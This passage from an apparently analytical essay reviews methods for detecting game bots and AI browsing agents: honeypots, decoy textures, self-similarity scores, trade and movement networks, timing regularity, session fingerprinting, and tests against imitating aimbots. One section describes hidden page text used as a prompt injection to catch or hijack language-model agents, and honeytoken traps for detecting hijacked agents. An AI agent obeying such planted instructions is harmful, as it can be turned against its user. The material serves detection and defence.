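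These cheats helped a human player, so a CAPTCHA would have been useless. Valve said it had extremely high confidence in every ban. That is the company's own assessment, but the reasoning is sound if ordinary play never touched the data. The number of bans does not show what share of cheaters the trap caught. Valve also could not expect to repeat the trick easily, because it fixed the underlying flaw and announced what it had done. Silicon Republic's *Valve uses ‘honeypot’ trap to ban 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023) was one of several reports that explained the trap.

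Hidden data can't catch an aimbot that analyses only the screen image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed AimTrap, a system that uses visible decoys against this kind of aimbot. It slightly changes the textures on a game's walls. The walls still look ordinary to a person, but the aimbot's image-recognition model detects a player there, so the aimbot aims at the wall. A second set of textures makes real players harder for the model to recognise.

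The wall textures lured the aimbot 96.9% of the time across varied distances and angles. The game's normal replay log records where each player was aiming, so the company can later search it for players whose aim repeatedly locked onto a decoy. Honest players also point at decoys as they look around, but their aim usually passes smoothly over them or rests at one spot.

Twenty people each played one match of Counter-Strike 2 honestly and one with the aimbot, on a map with 16 decoys. AimTrap flagged players who locked onto decoys at least three times, and classified all 40 matches correctly. XGuardian, an existing detector that analyses aiming movements, caught only 3 of the 20 cheating matches, partly because it failed to process several of them. The comparison favours AimTrap because the researchers had trained it on the same map and aimbot, but the results suggest that a well-chosen decoy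 can help where ordinary aiming data looks human.

The false positive rates in the study are too optimistic. In a separate test, AimTrap mistook 2.64% of honest encounters with a decoy for cheating. The researchers multiplied this rate by itself three times, which gives a chance of about 1 in 54,000 that an honest player is flagged. But that is the chance for someone who encounters exactly three decoys, and honest players had about 15 encounters in a match. The chance of at least three errors in 15 is

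P = 1 − Σ C(15, k) × 0.0264^k × 0.9736^(15−k), summed over k = 0, 1 and 2,

or about 0.66%. One honest player in 150 would be flagged in each match.

The error rate in the real matches was lower, at 1 encounter in 306. With that rate, the same calculation gives about 1 innocent player in 65,000 flagged per match. Counter-Strike 2 has about 900,000 players online at a time. If they all played one match, the first estimate would mean about 6,000 innocent players flagged, and the second about 14. The lower estimate is based on a single error. Both estimates also assume that errors are independent, but a player who likes to watch a particular corner may trigger the same decoy repeatedly.

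The altered textures barely affect honest players. They did not slow the game, and most of the 113 people surveyed could not tell which scenes contained them. The greater weakness is that the textures are tailored to a particular kind of image-recognition model. When the aimbot used a larger version of the same model, they lured it only 58.8% of the time. AimTrap picks textures at random for each match and deletes them from the player's computer afterwards to give cheat makers less opportunity to study them.

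This secrecy matters because a trap usually stops working once it is discovered. A CAPTCHA can be public and still work, as long as programs lack the ability it tests. Publishers can do little to stop programs from acquiring that ability as AI improves. They can replace a trap that has been discovered, though each replacement takes work and may catch fewer programs than the last.

### Hidden text on web pages

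The equivalent trap for a browsing agent is text that a person can't see but a language model will read and follow. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), web agents are especially vulnerable to instructions embedded in pages because they constantly process material from untrusted sources. Attackers use such instructions to take over an agent, but a site can use a harmless one, such as a request to include an unusual word in an answer, to check whether a model is reading the page.

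Published results are still limited. The most direct come from the survey experiment by Rilla and colleagues, where the hidden instruction caught 1.6% of participants and probably missed others. Obeying such an instruction is fairly good evidence that a program read the page, but ignoring it is only weak evidence that the participant was human.

An agent's owner can also set traps to detect whether someone has hijacked the agent. *AgentShield* (2026), which is unrelated to the system with changing forms, plants false passwords and tools that the agent has no legitimate reason to use. It detected 117 of 129 successful attacks (90.7%), with no reported false positives. But the attacks targeted GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. When the researchers tried to confirm the result with another set of attacks, fewer than 1% succeeded against current models, which left almost nothing to detect.

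That failed check is a bad sign for using hidden text to detect agents. AI companies are trying to make their models ignore instructions from web pages, because an agent that obeys them is dangerous to its user. A model that resists a malicious instruction will probably also resist a harmless one from a survey researcher, so this trap can stop working as models improve, even if nobody discovers it. Planted data like Valve's doesn't have this problem, because it detects a program by what it reads, whether or not the program obeys instructions.

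Hidden text also puts honest customers who use agents at risk. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a malicious site could recognise an agent and show it a page that human visitors never see. If legitimate shops routinely hid instructions for agents, agent makers would find it harder to treat all such text as hostile. An agent that obeyed a shop's hidden instruction could also spoil a genuine order.

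Among human visitors, people who use screen readers are the most likely to encounter the trap. A screen reader reads a page aloud from the browser's internal outline rather than from the image on the screen, so it may read out text that other people can't see. A site can mark the text so that screen readers skip it, but some agents use the same accessibility information and would skip it too. Adding a sentence that tells human readers to ignore the instruction would help, but a capable model might then ignore the instruction as well.

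Without such a warning, a blind participant in a paid survey could reasonably think the instruction is part of the study. If the researchers reject everyone who follows it, that person loses the payment because they did what the page asked.

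## Finding repetition and coordination in long records

A gold-farming bot that passes every test and avoids every trap still has to hunt and sell for hours a day, and the game's server records each action. Game companies search these records for characters that repeat themselves too closely and for groups of characters that act together. Human-looking clicks don't help a bot evade these searches, because the records show what a character did, not how the mouse moved. But both kinds of search need far more data than a website usually gets from one visit by an AI agent.

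### Measuring self-similarity

Lee and colleagues built their detector for Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul around a measure of repetition called self-similarity. The server logs distinguish between 109 and 229 types of event, depending on the game, such as killing a monster, picking up an item or making a trade. For each character, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide a week of play into windows of 300 seconds and count how often each type of event occurs in each window. The counts for one window form a vector, an ordered list of numbers.
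2. Compare each vector with a vector of the same length in which every number is 1. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: cos θ = Σaᵢ / (√n × √Σaᵢ²), where aᵢ is the count for event type i and n is the number of types.
3. Calculate σ, the standard deviation of these cosines, which measures how much they vary from window to window.
4. Calculate the self-similarity, H = 1 − σ/2.

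Suppose a game has only four types of event, and the counts in one window are 0, 1, 1 and 3. The cosine is 5 / (2 × √11), or about 0.75. It would be 0.5 if only one type of event had occurred, and 1 if all four had occurred equally often. The cosine therefore measures how evenly a character's activity is spread across the types of event, and doubling every count would not change it.

A bot whose windows have cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90 has a σ of about 0.005 and an H of about 0.998. A person who hunts for a while, sorts some items and then goes trading might have cosines of 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, which give a σ of 0.22 and an H of about 0.89. That difference is bigger than it looks because H can only range from 0.75 to 1. Counts can't be negative, so the cosines lie between 0 and 1 and σ is at most 0.5. These examples use three or four windows, but a real week has up to 2,016.

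The method discards a lot of information. A window with three kills and one looted item has the same cosine as a window with three trades and one deposit, and the order of events doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues had also looked at exact sequences of actions and found that bots produced few distinct ones for the amount they played. They chose counts because sequences take more computing to process. Discarding detail also has an advantage, because the calculation need not change when the game adds a new dungeon or monster.

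They tried windows of 300 to 1,800 seconds and got the best results with the shortest. Even shorter windows might have done better, but would have needed more computing. Five days of data worked slightly better than seven, but they used seven because the games shut down for maintenance once a week and most players follow the same weekly cycle.

### Combining self-similarity with other evidence

Self-similarity can make an inactive character look like a bot. A character that stands still all week has a cosine of zero in every window, so σ is 0 and H is 1, the most bot-like score possible. A character that plays very little can score high for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues therefore added 13 other features, including hours played, level, monsters killed, and items traded or stored. They combined the features using logistic regression, which gives each one a weight and turns the weighted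 sum into a probability that the character is a bot.

| Game | AUC, self-similarity alone | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 0.897 | 0.946 |
| Aion | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Blade & Soul | 0.828 | 0.940 |

A single number calculated from a week of play detects bots fairly well, though in Blade & Soul it rated a person as more bot-like than a bot about one time in six. The tests used only characters on which the game masters had agreed, between 260 and 346 per game, so accuracy in live use is probably lower.

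The weight on self-similarity was positive in Aion but negative in Lineage and Blade & Soul, which raises a question about how general the method is. Read literally, a negative weight means that a more repetitive character is less likely to be a bot, which contradicts the idea behind the detector. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that each weight describes one feature's effect with the others held constant. Repetitive characters also tend to play longer and generate more log entries, so the features overlap, and the model can give self-similarity a negative weight even if bots are more repetitive overall.

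The size of the effect also differs between games. In Aion, a rise of 0.001 in H multiplied the odds of being a bot by about 3.8, while in Lineage a rise of 0.1 reduced them by about 31%. A company can therefore reuse the calculation in another game but has to train the model again. Reuse still saved time, since the first system, for Lineage, took a year to develop and the versions for the other two games took two months.

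NCSoft used the system to block more than 15,000 bot users over about two years of live use. The method therefore works at the scale of a large game, but we can't tell from this count how many of the blocked players were innocent. To reduce the risk of blocking innocent players, Lee and colleagues added a filter that uses information from outside the game, such as whether a flagged character shares a network address with other bots or has a history of payments. Such a filter probably spares many paying customers, but it gives less protection to honest players who spend nothing.

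### Monitoring the detector for drift

Bots change, and so do games. Lee and colleagues check for this by calculating everyone's bot probability at regular intervals and correlating each set of results with the previous one. If the same characters keep getting similar scores, the correlation, x, stays high. A smoothed version reduces the effect of a single unusual day:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here λ is the weight given to the newest value, 0.15 in Lineage. If x is normally 0.95 and drops to 0.55 after an update, z first falls only to 0.89, then keeps falling if x stays low. When z leaves a range calculated from its last 60 values, the system retrains the model on the newest labelled examples. If the new model's AUC is below 0.9, the system alerts the staff.

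This should catch a sudden change, such as a new version of a popular bot. A gradual change is harder to detect, because each set of scores may closely resemble the one before even as the model slowly gets worse. A bot that the model has never detected won't affect the correlation. Retraining also requires a steady supply of new labels, so it is not fully automatic.

### Why varied behaviour costs a bot money

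A bot maker who knows about self-similarity can vary the bot's routine. Lee and colleagues argue that this reduces the bot's earnings, since a bot earns most by repeating the most profitable activity. As evidence, they found that players with higher self-similarity tended to be logged receiving game money more often. They add that a few random actions barely change H because frequent actions dominate it. To change H noticeably, a bot would have to change most of what it does.

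The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Lee and colleagues compared different players and measured income by the number of payments received, not their value. They didn't run the same bot with and without added variety, which would have shown how much income it loses. Some bots could perhaps lose little income by alternating between activities that pay almost equally well.

The case against playing less is stronger because it rests on simple arithmetic. A Lineage subscription cost $25 a month, which would buy about 6 million gold. A bot earning 50,000 gold an hour would have to play 120 hours a month, or about 30 hours a week, to cover that. The real break-even point is higher, because no bot in the data earned quite that much and the calculation leaves out computers and electricity.

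The same figures can be used to estimate how much profit a bot would lose by playing for only part of the week. In one week the average bot played for about 160 of the 168 hours. At 50,000 gold an hour, an account that kept this up for four weeks would earn about $133, or $108 after the subscription. At 60 hours a week it would earn $50, for a profit of $25. Cutting play by a little over 60% would cut profit by more than three quarters.

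New servers are an exception. Gold on one new server sold for at least ten times its price on established servers, which would bring the break-even point down to about three hours a week. Lee and colleagues found many bots there that played for less than ten hours a week on average, too little for self-similarity to detect them. The number of these bots fell as the price fell, so the detector is weakest when farmed gold is most valuable.

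### Following goods to a single character

Bots that play briefly still have to hand over what they collect. Blocked characters in the three games owned less than other characters, even though they played more, because they passed on their earnings quickly. The bots that played briefly on the new server also sent their goods to a central character, so a diagram of their trades looked like a star.

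In *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) looked for gold-farming networks in a month of trade logs from 2010. "Free money" is game money that one character gives another for nothing in return. Later work, including *Crime Scene Reconstruction* by Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), distinguished several roles within a group. Farmers collect money and items, merchants sell the items, and bankers store the proceeds.

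Stolen accounts leave a similar trail. In *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017), victims' characters gave away their goods, which passed through collecting characters to a bank. The researchers linked the trades by blacklisted network addresses and by where the characters met in the game world. One suspicious trade came from a new address but took place at a spot the known thieves used. The location is a useful lead, but honest players may meet there too.

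The most detailed study of trade is *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018), which used about 6 million Lineage transactions from April 2015 to June 2016. For one server where real-money trading seemed especially active, the researchers drew a network each week, with characters as points and trades as lines between them. An algorithm then divided the network into communities whose members traded mostly with each other. The researchers sorted the communities by shape and checked how many members NCSoft had banned for using a bot:

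| Shape | Communities | Share of traders | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large, mixed community | 1 | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 19 | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 732 | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 104 | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Isolated pairs and small groups | 471 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Most of the large stars are almost certainly gold-farming groups. Three quarters of their members played so little that the researchers classed them as light players, apparently to avoid bot detection, but they were still visible in the trade network. A detector that combines playing patterns with trades is harder to escape than one that uses either alone, because a farmer that plays less or varies its routine still has to get the goods to whoever sells them.

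A star doesn't prove that its members are a gold-farming group, because a guild treasurer who collects contributions from a hundred players would produce one too. The ban rate doesn't show how many stars have legitimate explanations like this, since the remaining third of members may be bots that nobody had caught.

The chains show that coordination does not imply automation. Lineage charged a duty on characters that made more than 40 shop transactions in a week. Groups of traders avoided it by passing their entire stock to a new character each time one reached the limit. These groups bought cheaply and sold at a profit, and the researchers count them as suppliers of real-money trading. Yet NCSoft had banned their members for botting at almost the same rate as members of the ordinary community. The chains therefore matter to a company trying to stop the sale of gold, even if one looking only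 for bots could reasonably ignore them.

The researchers treated trades from suppliers to ordinary players as likely real-money sales. These trades made up 5% of all transactions. Their weekly number correlated at 0.47 with the number of sales on two Korean trading websites, while other trades showed almost no correlation, which gives the method moderate support. The researchers estimated the market for Lineage goods at about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's 2014 sales, so gold farmers could afford to adapt. On older servers, some groups had replaced the simple star with several layers of subgroups, which may limit the damage when the company finds one of them.

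### Characters that move together

A trade network can expose a group only after it starts moving its goods. Shared movement may reveal it sooner. BotTRep, a system that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, looks for characters that follow similar paths through NCSoft's game Lineage W. It needs no examples labelled as human or bot, and works roughly as follows:

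1. Record each character's position once a minute for a whole day, up to 1,440 positions.
2. Convert the path into a vector using a neural network. During training, the network learns to give similar vectors to two parts of the same short stretch of path, and different vectors to unrelated stretches.
3. Group the vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a group only where enough of them lie close together and leaves everything else ungrouped.

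The network learns which places characters tend to visit one after another. Measuring the distance between characters on a map would be simpler, but it works badly in a game. When two bots hunt together and one dies, it reappears in a village and has to walk back. For a few minutes it is far from its partner, while a stranger may be nearer. Separate dungeons can also share the same coordinates, so two characters may appear to be in one place when they are not.

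In *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) require a group to have at least four members, a rule they settled with four experts on game bots and a legal adviser. One person can hardly control four or more characters at once over a long period, so prolonged coordination on that scale suggests a program. The rule excludes couples and friends who play in pairs, but it also misses any operator with three bots or fewer. Four friends who always hunt together could still form a group for a day, so reviewers look at many sessions before drawing a conclusion.

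To check whether one operator controls a group, the researchers use access information such as network addresses and devices. They connect any two characters that share at least one such detail, then score the group by counting the separate clusters. Suppose A and B share an address, B and C share a device, and D shares nothing with anyone. A, B and C form one cluster and D another, so the score is 2. A score of 1 means that every member is connected, directly or through others. Groups found by BotTRep averaged 1.008 at its strictest setting.

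This is good supporting evidence because the system formed the groups from movement alone. But the evidence can mislead in both directions. Four customers in one internet café would score 1, and an operator who used a different address and device for each of four bots would score 4.

### How precise the groups are

The 2026 system, L-BotTRep, does the same job on an ordinary processor. It trained on 1.5 million samples in about three and a half hours, while BotTRep took fourteen and a half hours on two graphics processors. Training speed matters because NCSoft retrains the system every week, when new content can change where everyone goes. L-BotTRep has been in use since late 2024, and the two systems together now cover seven games.

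Kim and colleagues tested it on two games, with about 45,000 players' paths from each. A setting called q controls how close paths must be to count as similar, and a higher q accepts looser matches. Precision here is the share of groups that NCSoft's own criteria confirmed as collective bots:

| q | Precision, Game A | Precision, Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
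| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Loosening q from 0.05 to 0.15 tripled the number of characters in groups, from about 1,800 to 5,500 in Game A. Precision fell less than one might expect. The access score stayed between 1.16 and 1.22 at looser settings, so it didn't reflect the full drop in precision. NCSoft still uses 0.05 almost always, because dealing with wrongly flagged players takes more effort than the extra groups are worth. It treats each group as a lead for human review.

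The precision figures are credible but not fully independent of the method. NCSoft keeps its criteria secret to make evasion harder. They include past bans, links between accounts, and how consistently a group's members behave. The last of these is close to what L-BotTRep looked for. The figures also don't measure how many groups the system missed.

In Game B, permitted automation can cause false positives in this kind of detector. A built-in mode keeps a character hunting near one spot for hours, so several honest players who switch it on in the same area may look like a group of bots. Reviewers of that game therefore don't accept a shared location as evidence, and also check login times and exact movements.

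Similar movement suggests that characters run the same routine, but payments to one account are much better evidence that they work for the same people. Members of a bot group often bought items at absurdly high prices, a common way of handing over money. In Game A, about 80% of the groups with such purchases had at least two members who had paid the same main recipient, compared with 1% to 2% of random groups of the same size. In Game B, the figures were 70% to 75% and 17% to 18%.

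Other shared routines can reveal a group. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, grouped characters that took almost the same number of minutes to gain each level. They then had the language model GPT-4o remove characters whose progress didn't match the rest of their group. The average access score improved in all three games, falling from 2.66 to 1.80 in one of them. The model had no access information, so the score is a separate check on its choices, but some of the improvement is automatic because a smaller group usually has fewer separate clusters. Measuring the model's contribution would require a comparison with removing the same number of characters at random.

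### Regular timing among AI agents

AI agents also leave long records when they keep using the same account. Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on software that woke them at fixed intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. People could also tell their agents to post at any time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to distinguish scheduled posts from prompted ones by how regular the gaps between an agent's posts were.

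The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours give about 0.02. Gaps of 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 3.5 hours have the same mean but give 1.2. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running on its own and values above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0.

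Record length mattered here too. When Li extended the data from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be, and reclassifying them alone lowered the share of regular accounts by 4.7 percentage points. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them, so many of the remaining labels must also be uncertain.

Li's main check on the labels was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, but it supports them only weakly because Li's two explanations of what followed contradict each other. Every agent had to log in again after the shutdown, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing. Li concludes that people returned first and regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice. But Li explains a later rise in regular accounts by saying that they needed no manual work to resume.

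*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts regular timing as evidence of automation. An account that posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, is not a person typing. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person, because an agent may respond to a mention, retry after an error, decide not to post, or stop when its owner closes the laptop. A site that treats irregular timing as proof of a human would therefore miss many agents.

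Li's clearest evidence of coordination came from four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A search for repetitive text would have missed them, because their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts. A language model can easily vary its wording, whereas gold farmers may lose income by varying their hunting. The accounts' timing was harder to disguise because they posted so many comments.

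Close timing still can't show who ran the accounts. Li attributes all four to one person but concedes that their varied text might point to several operators. A stated link to an owner can also mislead. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for studying coordination on Moltbook, found one account on the social network X connected to 2,328 agents, while the next most connected account had four. *MoltGraph* treats the large cluster as the platform's own activity, but anyone who only counted links could easily mistake it for an attack.

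### Recognising the model behind a session

On an ordinary website, the closest equivalent to a bot's routine is the way a particular language model works through a task. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who identified which of 14 models was operating a browser, had each model attempt 1,050 tasks. From each session they calculated 41 features, including the pauses between actions, the position of clicks and how far down the page the model scrolled. The average F1 score across the models was between 0.73 and 0.79 when the classifier had trained on the same kind of task. It fell sharply under other conditions:

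| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| The same set of tasks | 0.73–0.79 |
| A different set of tasks on the same site | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets of tasks on that site | 0.71–0.81 |
| Tasks on the other site | 0.26–0.30 |

Even when transferred between Wikipedia and Amazon, the classifier did better than guessing, but not by enough to rely on. A site can largely solve this problem by training the classifier on varied tasks from its own pages. The method resembles self-similarity in this respect, since the self-similarity calculation transfers from game to game but its weights do not.

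Models missing from the training data are harder to detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether its sessions stood out as unfamiliar. Most did so only somewhat better than chance. Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, had an AUC as low as 0.38 when it was left out, which is worse than guessing, apparently because its sessions looked like those of models in the training data. New models appear every few weeks, so a site would have to keep collecting examples and retraining the classifier, though fitting it took only about three seconds.

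The researchers also told four models to follow the same browsing procedure. The F1 of a classifier trained on sessions without those instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining on sessions with them raised it to 0.96. The models were still distinguishable, but by different signs. The classifier recognises a combination of model, instructions, control software and website.

### Shared software or a shared operator

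None of those four things identifies the person who sent the agent. Two strangers who use the same product at the same online shop will probably produce similar sessions, and one operator who uses two models with different control software may produce sessions with little in common. For example, Kang and colleagues found that AutoGen paused longest between actions, and they think this is because it calls its language model before each one. Any customer's AutoGen sessions would show the same pauses.

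The mix of agents on the web makes this mistake likely. In HUMAN Security's October data, 59% of agent requests came from Meta's Muse. If sessions were divided the same way, two agent sessions picked at random would both come from Muse about 35% of the time. A system that grouped visitors by similar behaviour would put thousands of unrelated Muse users together and might label them a botnet.

Similar behaviour is better evidence of a shared operator in games than on the web, because honest players normally control their own characters and make their own choices. NCSoft's Game B is the closest match to the web because its built-in hunting mode makes unrelated players behave alike. Sites will face the same problem whenever many unrelated people use the same legitimate agent.

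The access-information check may also fail, because agents that run in their maker's data centre can reach a site from the same small set of IP addresses, whoever sent them. Four unrelated customers could then get a score of 1, the same as four bots on one computer. A site would need details about the customer rather than the agent, such as the payment card, the delivery address or the account. Ten accounts that send concert tickets to one address are much better evidence of a single buyer than ten sessions with the same pauses, although people in an office or a large family might also share a delivery address.

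### Too little data in a single visit

A three-minute visit, typical of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, fits inside one of the 300-second windows that Lee and colleagues used. One window gives one cosine, and the standard deviation of a single number is zero, so H is 1. Every such visitor, human or agent, would get the most bot-like score. Shorter windows would avoid this, but they would mostly measure the structure of the task, since anyone who buys a ticket searches, chooses and pays.

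The other methods need even longer records. BotTRep uses a full day of movement, the trade networks cover a week, and Li required five posts. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed less, but only two or three of their 14 models were reasonably recognisable after ten events, compared with 13 after a hundred.

A site could get a longer record by linking one visitor's sessions, but this is often impossible. Game players have to log in, and their characters keep the same name, possessions and history for years, whereas an agent may start each task in a new browser with no cookies from earlier visits. Shoppers also don't trade with each other on a shop's website, so there is no trade network to examine, and detecting a group requires more than one visitor.

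Long records are therefore most useful on sites with persistent accounts, such as marketplaces, social networks and ticket sellers, and against operators who need to make many requests. Someone who copies a catalogue of a million products has to fetch a million pages. Like a gold farmer, that operator gets less done in the same time if they slow down or vary the order of the pages. Long records help less with a customer's assistant that buys one train ticket, because it makes few requests.

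## Testing a detector against imitation

Most published tests use the same programs for training and testing, but a live site or game also gets programs written after the researchers collected their data. Bot makers change whatever gets their bots caught, and some try to make them imitate people. A useful test therefore has to include bots that are new to the detector, some of which should imitate people well.

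### Holding out whole families of bots

In ordinary cross-validation, sessions from every bot end up in both the training and the test data. A harder version leaves out one whole family at a time:

1. Sort the automated sessions into families. Agents that share control software belong together even if different companies sell them, because they probably leave the same traces.
2. Train the detector on people and on every family except one.
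3. Set the threshold on human sessions from outside the training data, for example so that it flags 1% of them.
4. Measure how much of the missing family the detector catches at that threshold. Repeat this for each family, with several training runs each time.

Setting detectors to the same false positive rate makes them comparable. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.2% accuracy for a decision tree and 88.6% for a neural network. But the tree wrongly flagged 2.68% of honest play and the network 0.97%, so the accuracy figures don't show which is better.

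Some of the clearest results on unseen families come from network security, where detectors separate attacks from normal traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) left six attack families out of the training data, one at a time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of four models detected 76.2% of the unseen traffic on average, and the worst detected 22.8%. Only one unseen family was detected by all four models, probably because it resembled an attack in the training data. Results also varied widely between training runs. One model detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, so a researcher who trained it only once could have published either figure.

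A detector can have high summary scores and still miss every example of a new attack. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), every model missed all 159 examples of two unseen attack families. The weighted F1 score stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was normal. One model had an AUC of 0.755 because it tended to rank the attacks above normal traffic, but it never scored them high enough to cross the detection threshold.

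Detectors sometimes work on new material. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser defence that uses screenshots to identify pages designed to trick visitors, such as offers of fake software. The defence detected at least 99% of the pages from each of ten unseen campaigns, at a false positive rate of 1%. But some of these campaigns used the same kind of trick as campaigns in the training data. A new version of a familiar bot is probably much easier to catch than a new kind of bot.

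For browsing agents, the closest result so far comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who trained detectors on simulated bots. Most of those detectors often mistook Claude for a person. Wang and colleagues say their classifier is not designed to identify unseen agents as separate classes, but they think some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to unseen agents. They could test this by leaving each of their seven agents out of training in turn and checking only whether the detector labels the omitted agent human.

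### Holding out devices and dates

A detector can also learn to recognise the computers in a study. Nilforushan and colleagues reanalysed the browser data from Wang and colleagues with a simple classifier. Its AUC was 0.980 when the training and test data came from different groups of browsers, but only 0.618 when they came from different devices, so most of its apparent performance came from recognising particular machines.

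The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because the agents in the data ran on only seven devices. Holding out a device probably also removed some agents from the training data, which would make the test harder still. Checks for contradictions between the browser and its network requests held up best, with an AUC of 0.774 on unseen devices, compared with 0.540 for properties of the browser alone. Unlike an unusual screen size, which may just reflect the user's hardware, a contradiction is suspicious on any computer.

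A test by date trains the detector on sessions from before a certain day and tests it on later ones. A random split lets the detector train on sessions recorded after some of those it is tested on, which can't happen on a live site. The two tests could give very different results for browsing agents, because Skyvern's typing differed between two studies in the same year and the agents that send most of the traffic can change within months.

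It is best to run these tests separately before combining them, because if a detector fails on a new agent running on a new laptop six months later, nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

### Aimbots that imitate people

A bot can be new without trying to look human. Two studies of shooting games tested aimbots that did try.

Witschel and Wressnegger (2020), in *Aim Low, Shoot High*, tested an aimbot that imitated its user in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Two skilled players each played 15 matches with it and 15 without it on Valve's official servers. Valve looked for cheating with a scanner on the player's computer, a neural network that analysed behaviour, and experienced players who reviewed recordings of suspects. According to a 2018 presentation, the neural network detected 80% to 95% of cheats. Several months after the matches, Valve had not flagged the accounts.

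The benefit to the players was small. They killed opponents 4% to 5% faster and hit more of their shots, but each player got worse on at least one other measure. A small benefit can still matter at this level, because win rates in the game's two highest ranks differ by only about 5%.

The study shows that an imitator can get past a full commercial defence, but two players are too few to estimate how often this happens. A system that caught three quarters of similar cheaters would still miss both players one time in sixteen. These were also practice matches, where a human review could take weeks.

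Witschel and Wressnegger concluded that refining a detector's features is probably not enough. They suggested designing game objectives that force a bot to act repetitively and conspicuously, but did not say what those would be in a shooting game. Decoys are one possible answer. Shaikh, Ni and Dacier (2026), in *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs*, also argue that cheaters can evade behavioural detectors by imitation, and tested small decoy images that an aimbot mistakes for players. Most decoy sizes worked over 90% of the time on the image-recognition model they were designed for. The larger ones worked 60% to 90% of the time on other models, which is a fairly good result for a held-out test.

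In *GAN-Aimbots*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022) trained an aimbot on recordings of human mouse movement and tested it in Doom, an early shooting game. The aimbot raised the share of shots that hit from 31.1% to 42.7%, about the same improvement as a simple aimbot that moved the mouse by fixed rules. The main difference between the two was how easy they were to detect.

The detector was a neural network that examined less than a second of mouse movement around each shot. Kanervisto and colleagues varied how much the detector's makers knew about the cheat, an approach that is a good model for other tests. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest shots wrongly flagged equals the share of cheating shots missed. Random guessing gives 50%.

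| What the detector had trained on | Simple aimbot | Learned aimbot, version 1 | Learned aimbot, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of aimbot only | – | 41.9% | 38.3% |
| A similar aimbot | 21.1% | 30.0% | 33.2% |
| The same aimbot | 21.9% | 28.3% | 25.9% |
| The test data itself | 19.0% | 19.4% | 19.6% |

The detector was only a little better than guessing against an unfamiliar learned aimbot, but having a copy of the cheat helped considerably. The last row suggests that the learned aimbot's movements still differed from human ones, although it isn't a realistic test because the detector was trained on the test data.

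Equal error rates overstate how useful that difference was. If 1% of players cheat and a false accusation is as bad as a missed cheater, the detector was almost no better than flagging nobody when it judged the learned aimbot from single shots, even when it had trained on the test data.

Averaging the scores over many shots worked much better. Fewer than ten shots, or about seven seconds of play, were enough to detect the simple aimbots easily. With more shots, the error rate for the learned aimbot approached zero but did not reliably reach it. This result assumes that the game company has a copy of the cheat to train on, and the test data came from only four players.

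### How human reviewers did

Kanervisto and colleagues also asked six people to judge 60 video clips, each 30 seconds long. Three of them had experience of reviewing play for cheating, and the other three had played shooting games for more than a hundred hours. This is how often each group called a clip "definitely cheating":

| Clip | Experienced reviewers | Players |
|---|---|---|
| No aimbot | 4.4% | 0% |
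| Learned aimbot | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Simple aimbot | 33.3% | 71.1% |
| Stronger simple aimbot | 51.1% | 100% |

The experienced reviewers were more cautious than the players, because they knew of honest players who look inhumanly skilled. Both groups weakly suspected the learned aimbot, calling its clips suspicious or worse 33% of the time, compared with 13% for honest clips. Half a minute of footage was clearly not enough, though a reviewer who watched a whole match might do better.

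A company that relies on human review will therefore clear many players who use a good imitator, even if its detector correctly flags them. If the company then uses the reviewers' decisions as training labels, it will train the detector to classify the imitator as human.

### XGuardian in other games

Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026) tried to build a detector that would work in any shooting game. Their system, *XGUARDIAN*, needs only the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. It calculates the speed, acceleration and direction changes of the player's aim during about 1.5 seconds around each kill, then combines the results for all of the player's kills in a match. The main dataset covers 5,486 Counter-Strike 2 players, of whom 350 cheated. Staff of a commercial gaming platform checked the labels by hand.

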